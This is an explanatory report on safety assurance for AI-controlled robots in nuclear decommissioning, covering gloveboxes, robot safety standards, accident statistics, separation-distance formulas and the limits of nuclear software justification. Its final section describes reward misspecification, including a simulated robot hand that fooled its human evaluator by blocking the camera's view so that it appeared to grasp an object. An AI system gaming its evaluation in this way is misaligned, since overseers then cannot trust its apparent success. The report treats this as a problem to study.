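# Assuring the safety of AI-driven robots in hazardous remote handling

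## Remote handling and what AI adds to it

Remote handling means using a machine to do physical work on hazardous material or equipment while the operator stays behind a barrier or at a distance. Nuclear sites use it to move, cut, sort and inspect things that people cannot safely approach, such as spent fuel, the debris of damaged reactors and the inner parts of fusion machines. An operator controls some of these machines by hand, while others repeat a sequence of movements that an engineer programmed. Researchers and site operators are now adding artificial intelligence as learned components, which are parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training data or trial and error rather than written rules.

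The main reason to add AI to remote handling is the amount of work. The United Kingdom alone holds 4.9 million tonnes of legacy nuclear waste, according to *The robots are coming to clean up our nuclear sites*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service. Rustam Stolkin, who coordinated the EU-funded robotics project RoMaNS, expects the British clean-up to take over a hundred years and cost more than 200 billion euros, and he considers joystick control far too slow for it. Much of the waste also lies in jumbled heaps of uncatalogued objects, which a robot that can only repeat fixed motions cannot handle.

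Learning may help robots cope with that disorder, but it makes their safety harder to assure. An engineer can work out where the arm will go by reading a written program, but not by reading the numerical weights of a large neural network, so the usual ways of showing that a machine is safe no longer fully work.

### One job in a glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, through which a worker handles radioactive material. A hot cell is a larger, heavily shielded room for material so radioactive that nobody can stand beside it. The walls, windows and seals of both, along with the gloves of a glovebox, form the containment, the physical barrier that keeps the material away from people. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* (2025) lists contaminated pipework, cables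 and sharp objects among their remaining contents.

Suppose a short length of contaminated pipe lies in one of these boxes, and someone has to cut it in two and put the pieces into the correct waste container. Traditionally, a worker stands at the window, reaches into the gloves, steadies the pipe with one hand and works the cutter with the other. The worker sees and feels the pipe directly, but only the glove separates their skin from the cut end.

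In teleoperation, the worker controls a robot arm from a distance, usually through cameras and a hand controller. In the RrOBO project, engineers fitted an arm built by the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis into two active gloveboxes at Sellafield and used it to carry out a series of precise tasks. Sellafield Ltd reports that the containment stayed intact throughout. The worker still chooses every movement, but judges distance from a screen and may feel nothing when the gripper closes.

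A pre-programmed arm repeats positions, speeds and gripper commands that an engineer has specified in advance, so no operator has to steer it. This suits work in which each item arrives in the same place and shape as the last. Our pipe does not meet that condition, but plutonium packages come closer to it. Sellafield's new plant for repacking them has 50 automated gloveboxes in four lines and is meant to process more than 30,000 packages. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, reports in *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* that the gloveboxes have finished a 12-month test programme and that operation should start in 2029. The NDA does not describe the control software.

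The fourth way is an arm with learned components, which works out where the pipe is from camera images and chooses its own movements. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a laboratory version at the University of York. The team gave an industrial arm a two-finger gripper, put a 3D camera on either side of a mock glovebox, printed plastic "fuel pellets" for the arm to handle, and added a makeshift glass wall to interfere with the cameras' view. They trained the arm's controller in a simulated copy of the set-up because training takes far more attempts than is practical on real equipment. Their hazard analysis assumed that nobody corrects the arm by hand and that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety. It also assumed that objects are disentangled before the arm touches them, which excludes much of what an old glovebox contains.

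Working systems often mix these methods. In shared control, as RoMaNS developed it, the operator moves the arm towards an object while software turns the gripper to the angle that gives a good grasp. The University of Birmingham's *Our technologies* distinguishes this from "semi-autonomy", in which a person makes the high-level decisions and AI plans and executes them, and from "variable autonomy", in which the operator can switch between the joystick and autonomous control. Autonomy is also separate from learning, since a pre-programmed arm moves without anyone operating it and may contain no learned components.

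### Who can be harmed

Glovebox workers have the most to gain from a robot. Putting their hands in the box exposes them to sharp objects, contamination and awkward manual work, and working from a distance removes most of these hazards.

Other people are still exposed to the hazard, because someone has to install the robot, change its set-up and free it when it jams. In Sellafield's Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, an old waste store where robots run written programs, changing a program or equipment can mean sending people into a contaminated cell. Nuclear Engineering International's *Simulators and waste handling* describes this as uncomfortable, costly and "not without risk". The Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a joint venture of British nuclear bodies and the University of Manchester, has built a simulator to reduce these entries. World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield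 robots* reports that a four-legged robot carried a laser scanner into the silo to map it, so that engineers could test robot programs on a virtual copy first.

This changes how one should count a robot's mistakes. A dropped tool or a jammed gripper hurts nobody at the time, but if someone has to enter the area as a result, that person receives a radiation dose.

People who never go near the robot also depend on the containment. A torn glove or a broken seal can let radioactive dust into the room, and it may spread further. The robot can itself put the containment at risk, as at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where the operator, TEPCO, is using an arm about 22 metres long and weighing 4.6 tonnes to reach the melted fuel in Unit 2. The arm passes through an opening in the reactor's containment vessel with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres, and the metal box that houses it outside serves as part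 of the containment boundary. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) sets out what operators will do if the arm fails inside. They would first withdraw it into the box. If the tip has failed, they would cut it off and recover the rest, which would end the investigation. If the arm will not come out, they would consider cutting through the arm itself. An isolation valve can close off the vessel, but presumably not while an arm is lying through it, so switching the robot off and leaving it in place is a poor response to a fault.

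### The learned components

Three kinds of learned component matter here, and the most familiar is image recognition. Engineers show a neural network many pictures with the correct labels and adjust its weights until its own labels match. In the glovebox, such a network would label one patch of the camera image as pipe, another as cutter and another as glove. The network doesn't move the robot, but if it labels a glove as a rag, even a grasping program that works correctly will grasp the glove as if it were a rag.

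A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action, written *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the current observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps forces) and *a* is the next movement command. The robot evaluates π many times a second, and each action changes what it observes next, so small errors can build on one another. Two common ways to obtain π are reinforcement learning and learning from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries movements, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each, such as plus ten for a pellet in the right tray and minus five for a collision. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, but the reward can leave out something the engineer cared about. In learning from demonstrations, a skilled operator does the job many times by teleoperation while a computer records the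 camera view and the operator's commands. A neural network then learns to produce similar commands from similar views, though the demonstrations can leave out situations that the operator never met.

The third kind, the vision-language-action model, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the short piece of pipe in the left-hand container", and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on huge collections of pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. This is attractive for decommissioning because one network might handle jobs for which nobody wrote a program. But because the same network identifies objects, reads the instruction and chooses the movement, an engineer often has no way to check that the robot has identified the right pipe before it moves.

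### In use and on trial in late 2026

No operator of the systems below reports using a vision-language-action model. In most of the handling work, a person or a written program still chooses the movements.

Sellafield's four-legged robot Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, has gone furthest towards routine use. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* traces it from a three-day trial in 2021 to inspection rounds in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24, and to a run in 2025 with the operator outside the licensed site. The company now intends to make Spot part of normal operations. Spot mainly looks and measures, but in a trial announced in February 2026 it also swabbed for contamination. Health physics staff at Sellafield take hundreds of swabs a day by wiping surfaces with paper filters, and RAICo built a tool that lets the robot do the same. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot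 swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a haptic controller, a hand-held device that returns a sense of touch, and software that turns the operator's hand movements into commands for Spot's arm, so a person chose the wiping motion. The trial took place in an area containing radioactive material, but the "contamination" on the swab was blue chalk, so it tested the motion and the tool more than the handling of a real spill. Software places the robot's feet, and the company does not say whether any of that software is learned.

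At Oldbury, a closed power station in south-west England, Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS) is running trials of robot arms on fuel element debris, the material that once housed the nuclear fuel. NRS announced the work in its *Latest news* on 30 June 2026. Operators currently wear full protective clothing and reach over thick walls with long gripping tools, as Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* explains. In the trial they teleoperate an arm instead, so a person still chooses the movements. The arm copies the operator's hand and lets the operator feel resistance when it grips something, according to the trade publication Tomorrow's World Today.

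RAICo is also testing software that can override the operator. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) describes a software layer between the operator and the robot that estimates what the operator is trying to do and alters commands before they reach the robot. It can stop an arm from coming too close to a wall, or keep the gripper shut when the operator tries to open it at the wrong moment. A wrong estimate would presumably leave the operator unable to put something down. Salivio does not report whether the estimate comes from a learned component. Three British nuclear organisations are exploring the system, including NRS, which is interested in it for training.

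Auto-SAS, also at Oldbury, would sort mixed radioactive waste without a person working the controls. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* announces up to £9.5 million for the project over four years. At present, when operators cannot safely separate a mixed batch, they treat all of it as the more hazardous and more expensive category. In Auto-SAS, sensors will categorise each item, and robotic manipulators will then grasp it and send it down the appropriate waste route. The first phase runs to August 2027 and uses no radioactive material; a demonstration on real waste follows. According to the tender on the government's Contracts Finder (2024), the move to site depends on factory tests and on the NRS process for justifying safety and design. Software will choose the movements, but the NDA has not said how much of that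 software is learned. Recognising an unfamiliar object in a heap now nearly always involves a trained network, but deciding its category from a radiation reading may need only a fixed threshold.

The Fukushima arm runs on written programs. TEPCO's engineers developed each movement on full-size mock-ups. An operator then uses a mouse to step the real arm through the verified program, watching joint angles and speeds, camera images and a virtual model of the surroundings. A second machine, a two-armed manipulator inside the metal box, changes tools and cameras under direct remote control. TEPCO mentions no learned component in either machine. The trouble so far has been mechanical. In July 2026 the brake on one joint would not release, and the company concluded that the motor needed replacing. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports that the arm began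 investigating the reactor on 2 October and that debris removal is expected next year. Two earlier rounds with a simpler device brought out about 0.9 grams of debris. The reactor, Unit 2, is one of three that together hold some 880 tons. Ida's *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (2026) reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan a consortium to bring AI robots to the site.

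Robots have worked more independently elsewhere, mostly on inspection. Engineering Update's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* describes one that ran autonomously for 35 days in the Joint European Torus, a British fusion facility. For handling, Stolkin claims that RoMaNS was the first project in the world to use an autonomous, AI-controlled robot in a radioactive environment. A robot arm with learned control in a nuclear plant is therefore more than a laboratory idea, but a demonstration is far from routine service, and there is little operating experience from which to estimate how often such an arm fails.

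### Two requirements

Barry Lennox, who leads nuclear robotics research at the University of Manchester, said in a statement quoted by The Engineer that AI brings the additional problems of making sure that it does what people expect and that it does not cause damage or put people at risk. These are separate requirements. A robot *does what the operator intends* when it achieves the result the operator wanted from the instruction, with the right object and in the right place. A robot *does not harm people* when its behaviour does not injure anyone or expose anyone to hazardous material, including people who enter later and people outside the containment.

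In the pipe example, the operator tells a robot arm with a learned controller to put the cut piece in the left-hand container. The arm takes the shortest route and drags the sharp end across one of the built-in gloves, tearing it, before placing the piece in the container. It has met the first requirement but failed the second. A camera pointed at the container would record a success, even though the next worker to use that glove would put a hand into contamination.

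Engineers train and test a robot against what somebody wrote down, and "put the pipe in the container" does not mention gloves, even though the operator surely intended, in the everyday sense, for the glove to stay whole. Keeping harm as its own requirement means someone has to write down that the gloves must stay intact. The York team did this in its hazard analysis, and the requirements Imrie and Stefanakos list from it include correct classification and placement of objects as well as preservation of the glovebox itself. An AI-controlled glovebox is also the subject of an experimental safety case, a structured argument for why a system is safe enough to use.

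In the opposite failure, the arm moves safely but doesn't follow the operator's instruction. Putting the pipe gently into the wrong container causes no immediate harm. But if the pipe is intermediate-level waste and the container is for low-level waste, people further along the disposal route will handle something more radioactive than its label indicates.

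## Conventional robot safety and the assumptions that learning breaks

Factories have used robot arms since the early 1960s, and engineers have mostly protected people from them without relying on the robot's program. They put the arm behind a fence, install a switch that cuts its power when someone opens the gate, and limit its speed and force with separate safety circuits. If the program sends the arm to the wrong place, the arm may wreck a workpiece, but no one is inside the fence to be hit.

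The same protections are the obvious place to start with a learned controller, since cutting the power doesn't require understanding the neural network. However, some of them rely on assumptions about software that don't hold for learned controllers, and others work only if nothing fragile is within the arm's reach.

### Fences, stops and limits

The simplest protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. The interlock is a switch that cuts power to the robot when the gate opens and keeps it off until someone closes the gate and resets the system. Where people come and go often, engineers may replace the gate with a light curtain (a set of parallel light beams) or a laser scanner that sweeps the floor. Anything that breaks a beam triggers an automatic halt, called a protective stop. An emergency stop also halts the robot, but only when a person presses a button.

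Other protections leave the robot running and limit what it can do. Metal end stops or monitoring software keep the arm inside a set workspace. A speed limit gives someone nearby time to move away, and a force limit stops the arm when it meets more resistance than it should. During set-up work inside the fence, the robot can move only while the worker keeps a handheld enabling switch pressed.

Each of these is a safety function, one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. Performance levels (PL) run from a, the least demanding, to e. Safety integrity levels (SIL) are a parallel scale, of which machinery uses levels 1 to 3. A function at PL d, roughly SIL 2, may have a chance of between one in ten million and one in a million of failing dangerously in any hour. The higher rate is equivalent to one dangerous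 failure in about 114 years of continuous running.

Designers reach these levels by duplicating components, having the channels check each other, and calculating the probability of failure from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors. Software bugs have no comparable failure rate, so the standards require a strict development process instead. Neither method suits a neural network well.

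### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot once someone has installed it for a particular task, with a tool and safeguards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both in February 2025, the first since 2011. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that they became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that a robot meets the EU Machinery Directive requirements that the standards cover.

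The old edition required PL d for all safety-related control functions. The new edition sets a default for each function: PL d for the protective stop, the enabling switch and the reduced-speed limit of at most 250 millimetres per second, but only PL c for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. The new edition also adds a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only PL b.

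Most of the revision makes older expectations explicit. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. She has chaired the ISO group responsible for robot safety and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots. She also points out that a "robot cell" does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people.

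The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas for keeping people and robots apart are now in a normative annex, which a designer has to follow to claim compliance. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of Part 1, avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. This is sensible, since a gentle arm can still injure someone if its gripper holds a knife. ISO's list of main changes includes functional safety and cybersecurity but not machine learning.

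Sources disagree on whether the standard covers teleoperated arms. A summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists "tele-operated manipulators" among the robots the standard excludes, and so does a German abstract that cites the 2024 draft. The scope in the published English text does not list them as excluded. The published text should prevail, and the summary probably repeats older wording. But ANSI also defines an industrial robot as "automatically controlled", which clearly describes an arm with a learned controller but arguably not one that only copies an operator's hand.

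The nuclear exclusions matter more. Part 1 does not cover hazards from use in nuclear environments, from ionising radiation, or from loads that are dangerous in themselves (ISO's example is "radiating materials"). It also excludes mobility hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, which presumably includes the arm on Sellafield's Spot. An operator can still use the standard's principles, and buying a compliant arm gives some assurance that its protective stop will work, but not that stopping is the right response when the arm is holding an open container of plutonium.

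### What people were doing when robots killed them

The most careful count of fatal robot accidents is Layne's (2023) *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each account, and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was maintaining the robot. Seventeen of those accounts describe the maintenance, and in 12 the job was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

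Maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the deaths in the first half of the period and 73 per cent in the second. Some of that increase may come from better records, because the census began allowing longer written accounts in 2011.

Two deaths show how a person can end up beside a running robot. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death in which a 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor and then asked the operator to restart the robots. The employee watched two complete cycles to check that the fault had gone, stepped into one robot's area during the third, and died when the robot came down. In September 2026 workers at a South Korean food factory stopped a pallet-loading machine because of a fault and later restarted it, apparently without noticing that a contractor was still inside. He died four days later, as 설 (2026)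 reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*.

In other cases, someone bypassed the safeguard or may have done so. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts how a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, to death in 1981 after he climbed over a fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. A lawsuit over a death at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025 alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a machine's safety interlock. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which relays the Detroit News, adds that the machine's supplier blames the plant's working procedures.

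Newer counts include many more injuries and few deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents in the US workplace safety regulator's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, and the typical injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved a week or less off work and one led to death benefits. The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. The claims cover more than robots hitting people. A fifth were for overexertion and similar strains, and in at least 202 the robot had no power. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

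These totals depend on what the researcher counts as a robot. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), notes that injury records have no standard code for robots. An earlier NIOSH count, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, more than Layne's 41 over a shorter period. None of the counts gives a rate per hour of robot operation. Carr (2023), in a set of NIOSH slides titled *Robotics research in other industries*, concludes from Layne's count that traditional robots have a good safety record, which seems fair for a quarter of a century of American industry. But that record covers only traditional robots, so we can't use it to estimate how often a learned controller would hurt someone.

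When a robot jams or drops things more often, people have to go inside the fence more often, and most of the deaths in Layne's study occurred in that situation. A learned policy may also make each visit riskier. A technician who has watched a pre-programmed arm repeat its cycle can roughly predict where it will move next, but a learned policy can change the arm's path when an object's position changes.

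### Keeping a person at a distance

Where there is no fence, the robot has to stop before a person reaches it, an approach called speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear. As a person crosses the warning field, the controller reduces the robot's speed in proportion to the remaining distance, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field.

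The size of the protective field comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. S_h is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. S_r is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking.

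The other three terms are allowances. C, the intrusion distance, covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule C = 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can reliably detect, so a curtain with *d* = 30 needs an extra 128 millimetres. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

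In this example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed set by the standard ISO 13855, while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The three allowances total 0.2 metres. The last column shows the effect of replacing the ordinary sensor with a learned person-detector that takes 0.3 seconds longer to process each image.

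| Term | Ordinary sensor | Learned detector, 0.3 s slower |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.12 m |
| S_r, robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
| S_s, robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r, allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| S, total | 1.09 m | 1.87 m |

The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the separation they need. A designer can compensate by giving the robot more floor space or running it more slowly.

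The separation distance also depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives a distance of 0.35 metres for a small arm at a shared table, assuming that the person moves towards the robot at no more than 0.8 metres per second. ISO 13855 uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand, which would increase the distance to 0.63 metres with everything else the same.

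Engineers may want a learned detector despite the delay because a laser scanner does not distinguish a person from a trolley, and the robot loses time by slowing for both. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* addresses this loss by distinguishing people from machines. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people in the workspace so that the robot can move at the highest speed allowed for their distance.

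The formula fails when the detector misses someone altogether. It compares the required distance S with a measured one, and if the network labels the person as a trolley, or as nothing, there is no measured distance to compare. The robot then continues at full speed, even if S is ten metres. A larger Z_d doesn't help, because it allows only for error in the position of a person the sensor has found.

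An engineer also cannot count on the next image to correct the mistake. The network may miss a person crouching in a white protective suit in every frame, so at thirty frames a second it may repeat the same error thirty times. Suppose one person approaches each hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, which would be a very good result by the usual measures of image recognition. It would still miss 100 people per million hours, a hundred times the highest rate allowed under PL d.

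### Five assumptions about software

One possible solution to this problem is to develop the detector as carefully as any other safety software. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites, commissioned the consultancy Adelard to examine how far this could work. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) had already found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that the guidance beneath them needed interpreting for machine learning. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes in more detail how learning undermines the assumptions behind conventional assurance. Five of these assumptions matter most for a robot.

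Conventional assurance assumes a complete specification. An engineer can write one for an interlock, such as "if the gate opens, remove power from the motors within a stated time". Nobody can write one for "find the pipe", because it would have to give the right answer for every possible image, including those in which a rag and glare hide the pipe. As Adelard observes, anyone who could write that specification could probably build the function without AI. Developers therefore state a broad requirement and collect labelled examples, which become the real specification. If hardly any examples show a glove lying across a pipe, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the written requirement.

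Reviewers of conventional software also expect to trace the design intent into the code. They can take a requirement such as "never exceed 250 millimetres per second" and find the lines that enforce it and the tests that exercise those lines. A trained network has no such lines, only weights that the training algorithm has adjusted together. Reviewers can inspect the data and the reward, where the engineers expressed their intent, but they can't trace that intent to a particular part of the network. For example, a penalty for touching the gloves shows what the engineers wanted but not whether the policy learned it.

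Conventional safety practice also assumes that people can find faults and remove them. A conventional bug is systematic: the same conditions trigger it each time, so an engineer can reproduce it, locate the cause and correct it. Adelard accepts that a trained network's failures are also systematic in principle. But nobody can describe the set of inputs that cause them, so it is more practical to treat them as random. They still differ from the random failures of a relay, for which engineers have long records and can trace how one broken part affects the rest of the system. Adelard avoids the word "fault" for AI components because it is unclear what the faulty part would be, and considers it effectively impossible to eliminate every error.

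Testing also assumes that a correct result for one input is evidence about similar inputs. An engineer who tests a speed limiter at 240, 250 and 260 millimetres per second can read the code to check that nothing odd happens at 245. A neural network's output can change abruptly between two inputs that look almost identical to a person, and no one can rule this out by reading the weights. Testing every input is impossible too, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades each, has about 10 to the power of 24,082 possible versions. Adelard adds that unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that the training data represents poorly. These include inputs that arise when another component has failed, which is when a safety function is most needed.

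Finally, engineers working on conventional systems expect a small change to have local effects. If they correct the gripper code, they test the gripper thoroughly and run a set of standard checks on the rest. But retraining a network to recognise pipes in poor light can alter its response to every image, including how it labels gloves in good light. Predicting these side effects is currently infeasible for all but the simplest models, according to Adelard, so each correction means repeating all the tests. This is a serious burden for a glovebox robot, because its developers will keep encountering objects they had not thought of. A network that keeps learning while in use would be worse, since its behaviour could change after the last test, and Adelard largely sets such systems aside.

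These objections are not equally strong. Conventional specifications have gaps too, and conventional programs can behave strangely between two test points. The loss of traceability seems to me the most damaging of the five, because engineers need a readable program to work around the other problems. The importance of these objections also depends on the component. A small network that reads three temperature sensors is far easier to check than one that takes camera images and spoken instructions. Adelard judges that, except in the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software.

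### The two legs of a nuclear software justification

British nuclear operators justify a computer-based system with two separate bodies of evidence, or "legs". The first, production excellence, demonstrates that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence building, is a thorough assessment of the finished system by people who do not rely on its developers and so may find faults that remain despite good practice.

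Production excellence normally rests on compliance with accepted standards, but machine learning has little settled practice to comply with. Developers experiment with data and algorithms until the results improve, and good practice may soon be out of date. More fundamentally, Adelard argues that even if the standards were settled, compliance would prove less than it does for conventional software. Good practice is valuable because each stage catches errors from the stage before, as when a code review reveals a misread requirement, but reviewing a network's weights cannot do this. A team could document its data perfectly, follow every step of its process and still produce a network that mistakes a glove for a rag.

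Independent assessors face the same obstacle. They can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program that evaluates the network will not crash, but not that the network's answers are right. To check the answers, they are often limited to black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and look at the outputs, and they cannot show that they have tested enough of the possible inputs.

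Having two weak legs is worse than having one, because neither can make up for the other. Both are weakened because nobody can read how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Compensating by testing alone would take discouragingly many failure-free hours. Adelard does not rule out AI on nuclear sites. British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, and a robot that takes people out of danger may reduce the total risk even if it is less reliable than conventional software. The operator then needs something other than the network's own reliability to limit the harm it can do.

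### Whether the old protections are enough

Existing fences, stops and limits are the obvious candidates for keeping people safe around a robot that learns. An interlock cuts the power whatever the policy commands, and a fence separates the arm from the workers even if those commands are random. By this argument, the five broken assumptions affect how well the robot does its job but leave people as safe as before.

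I think this is largely right for a closed cell with bounded force. Suppose a learned arm sorts solid waste inside a steel enclosure that can withstand the hardest blow the arm can deliver. There are no windows, gloves or pipes within reach, nothing in the waste can burn or release dust, and a PL d interlock guards the door. The arm can strike a worker only if the interlock fails or someone defeats it, and neither depends on the policy. ISO 10218 also includes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, so the braking figures in the separation formula can hold whichever software commands the motion. The workers at the cell are well protected, even if the arm puts some waste in the wrong container.

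How often the controller triggers a protection can affect how often that protection fails. Suppose a limit switch fails independently on one demand in a thousand. A pre-programmed arm that reaches the limit once a year would pass it about once in a thousand years, whereas an arm whose learned policy takes it to the limit every day would pass it, on average, once in just under three years. This applies to protections that engineers rate per demand, because performance levels are failure rates per hour and already allow for frequent use.

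The argument fails in the glovebox because the fence is the containment, and part of the containment is gloves. The arm has to work within centimetres of them with enough force to cut a metal pipe, and no single force limit both permits the cut and protects a glove. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 1 megapascal over a square centimetre, but 100 megapascals through a sharp edge touching one square millimetre. ISO 10218 sets pressure limits for sharp contacts as well as force limits for broad ones, as IBF Solutions explains, but these limits are meant to prevent injury to people and do not indicate when a glove tears.

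Experiments with sharp tools show that the harm a robot arm can do depends on what it is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight robot with tools such as a screwdriver and a knife and ran it against lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. The cut end of a contaminated pipe is fairly similar to those tools, and the robot has to carry it past the gloves.

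A workspace limit could keep the gripper away from the gloves, but the gloves hang loose, and the pipe may stick out well beyond the gripper. The limit therefore has to change with the positions of the gloves and the pipe. If a learned image recogniser supplies those positions, the limit is only as trustworthy as the recogniser, and all five problems apply to the safety function itself.

Limits on motion may not prevent a robot from dropping its load. If the policy opens the gripper at the wrong moment, the arm may be stationary, well inside its workspace and exerting no force on anything, so no motion limit will trigger as the container falls. Stopping the arm can also leave a hazard. Under the 2025 standard, a normal stop should not unintentionally release the load, but an arm that holds a leaking container indefinitely is not in a safe state, and someone may have to go in to remove the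 container.

When robots share space with people, safety again depends on a person-detector, which may miss someone. The stopping distance can also depend on learned software. A fixed arm brakes and stays where it is, but a walking robot has to keep its balance while it stops, and cutting its power may make it fall on somebody. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper therefore does not claim a certified separation distance, only a bound calculated from the longest stopping time measured. A new version of the policy would presumably require new measurements.

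## How a learned robot departs from what the operator meant

When an operator tells a robot to put a cut piece of pipe in the left-hand container, several steps separate the operator's purpose from the movement of the arm. Before the job, engineers have to turn that purpose into something a training algorithm can score. During the job, the robot has to use its cameras to identify what is in the glovebox, match the operator's words to one of the objects, and move. A failure at any of these steps can put the wrong object in the container or tear a glove.

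Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, looked for such failures when they began the experimental safety case for an AI-controlled glovebox. They imagined adding an AI controller to a real glovebox with two robot arms. At each decision the controller would face, they compared the true state of the glovebox with the state recorded in the robot's software, because hazards arise where the two differ. If the software records an empty gripper while the gripper still holds a pipe, an ordinary command to withdraw the arm will drag the pipe past the gloves. They thought the possible harms were cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, after a complete system failure, direct exposure.

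They also list poor goal specification among the root causes. Comparing the software's picture of the glovebox with reality will not reveal this fault, because the picture can be accurate while the robot pursues the wrong goal.

### A goal written down wrongly

The expected total reward in reinforcement learning is E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Anything the engineers want from the robot has to affect r. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and the result the engineers wanted, so the policy can score well without achieving that result.

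In a well-known example from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without specifying a reward themselves. They showed a person pairs of video clips and asked which was closer to the goal, and the training algorithm inferred a reward from the answers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts that the person saw the scene from only one angle, and the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object. From that angle, this looked like a grasp, so it earned the reward. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

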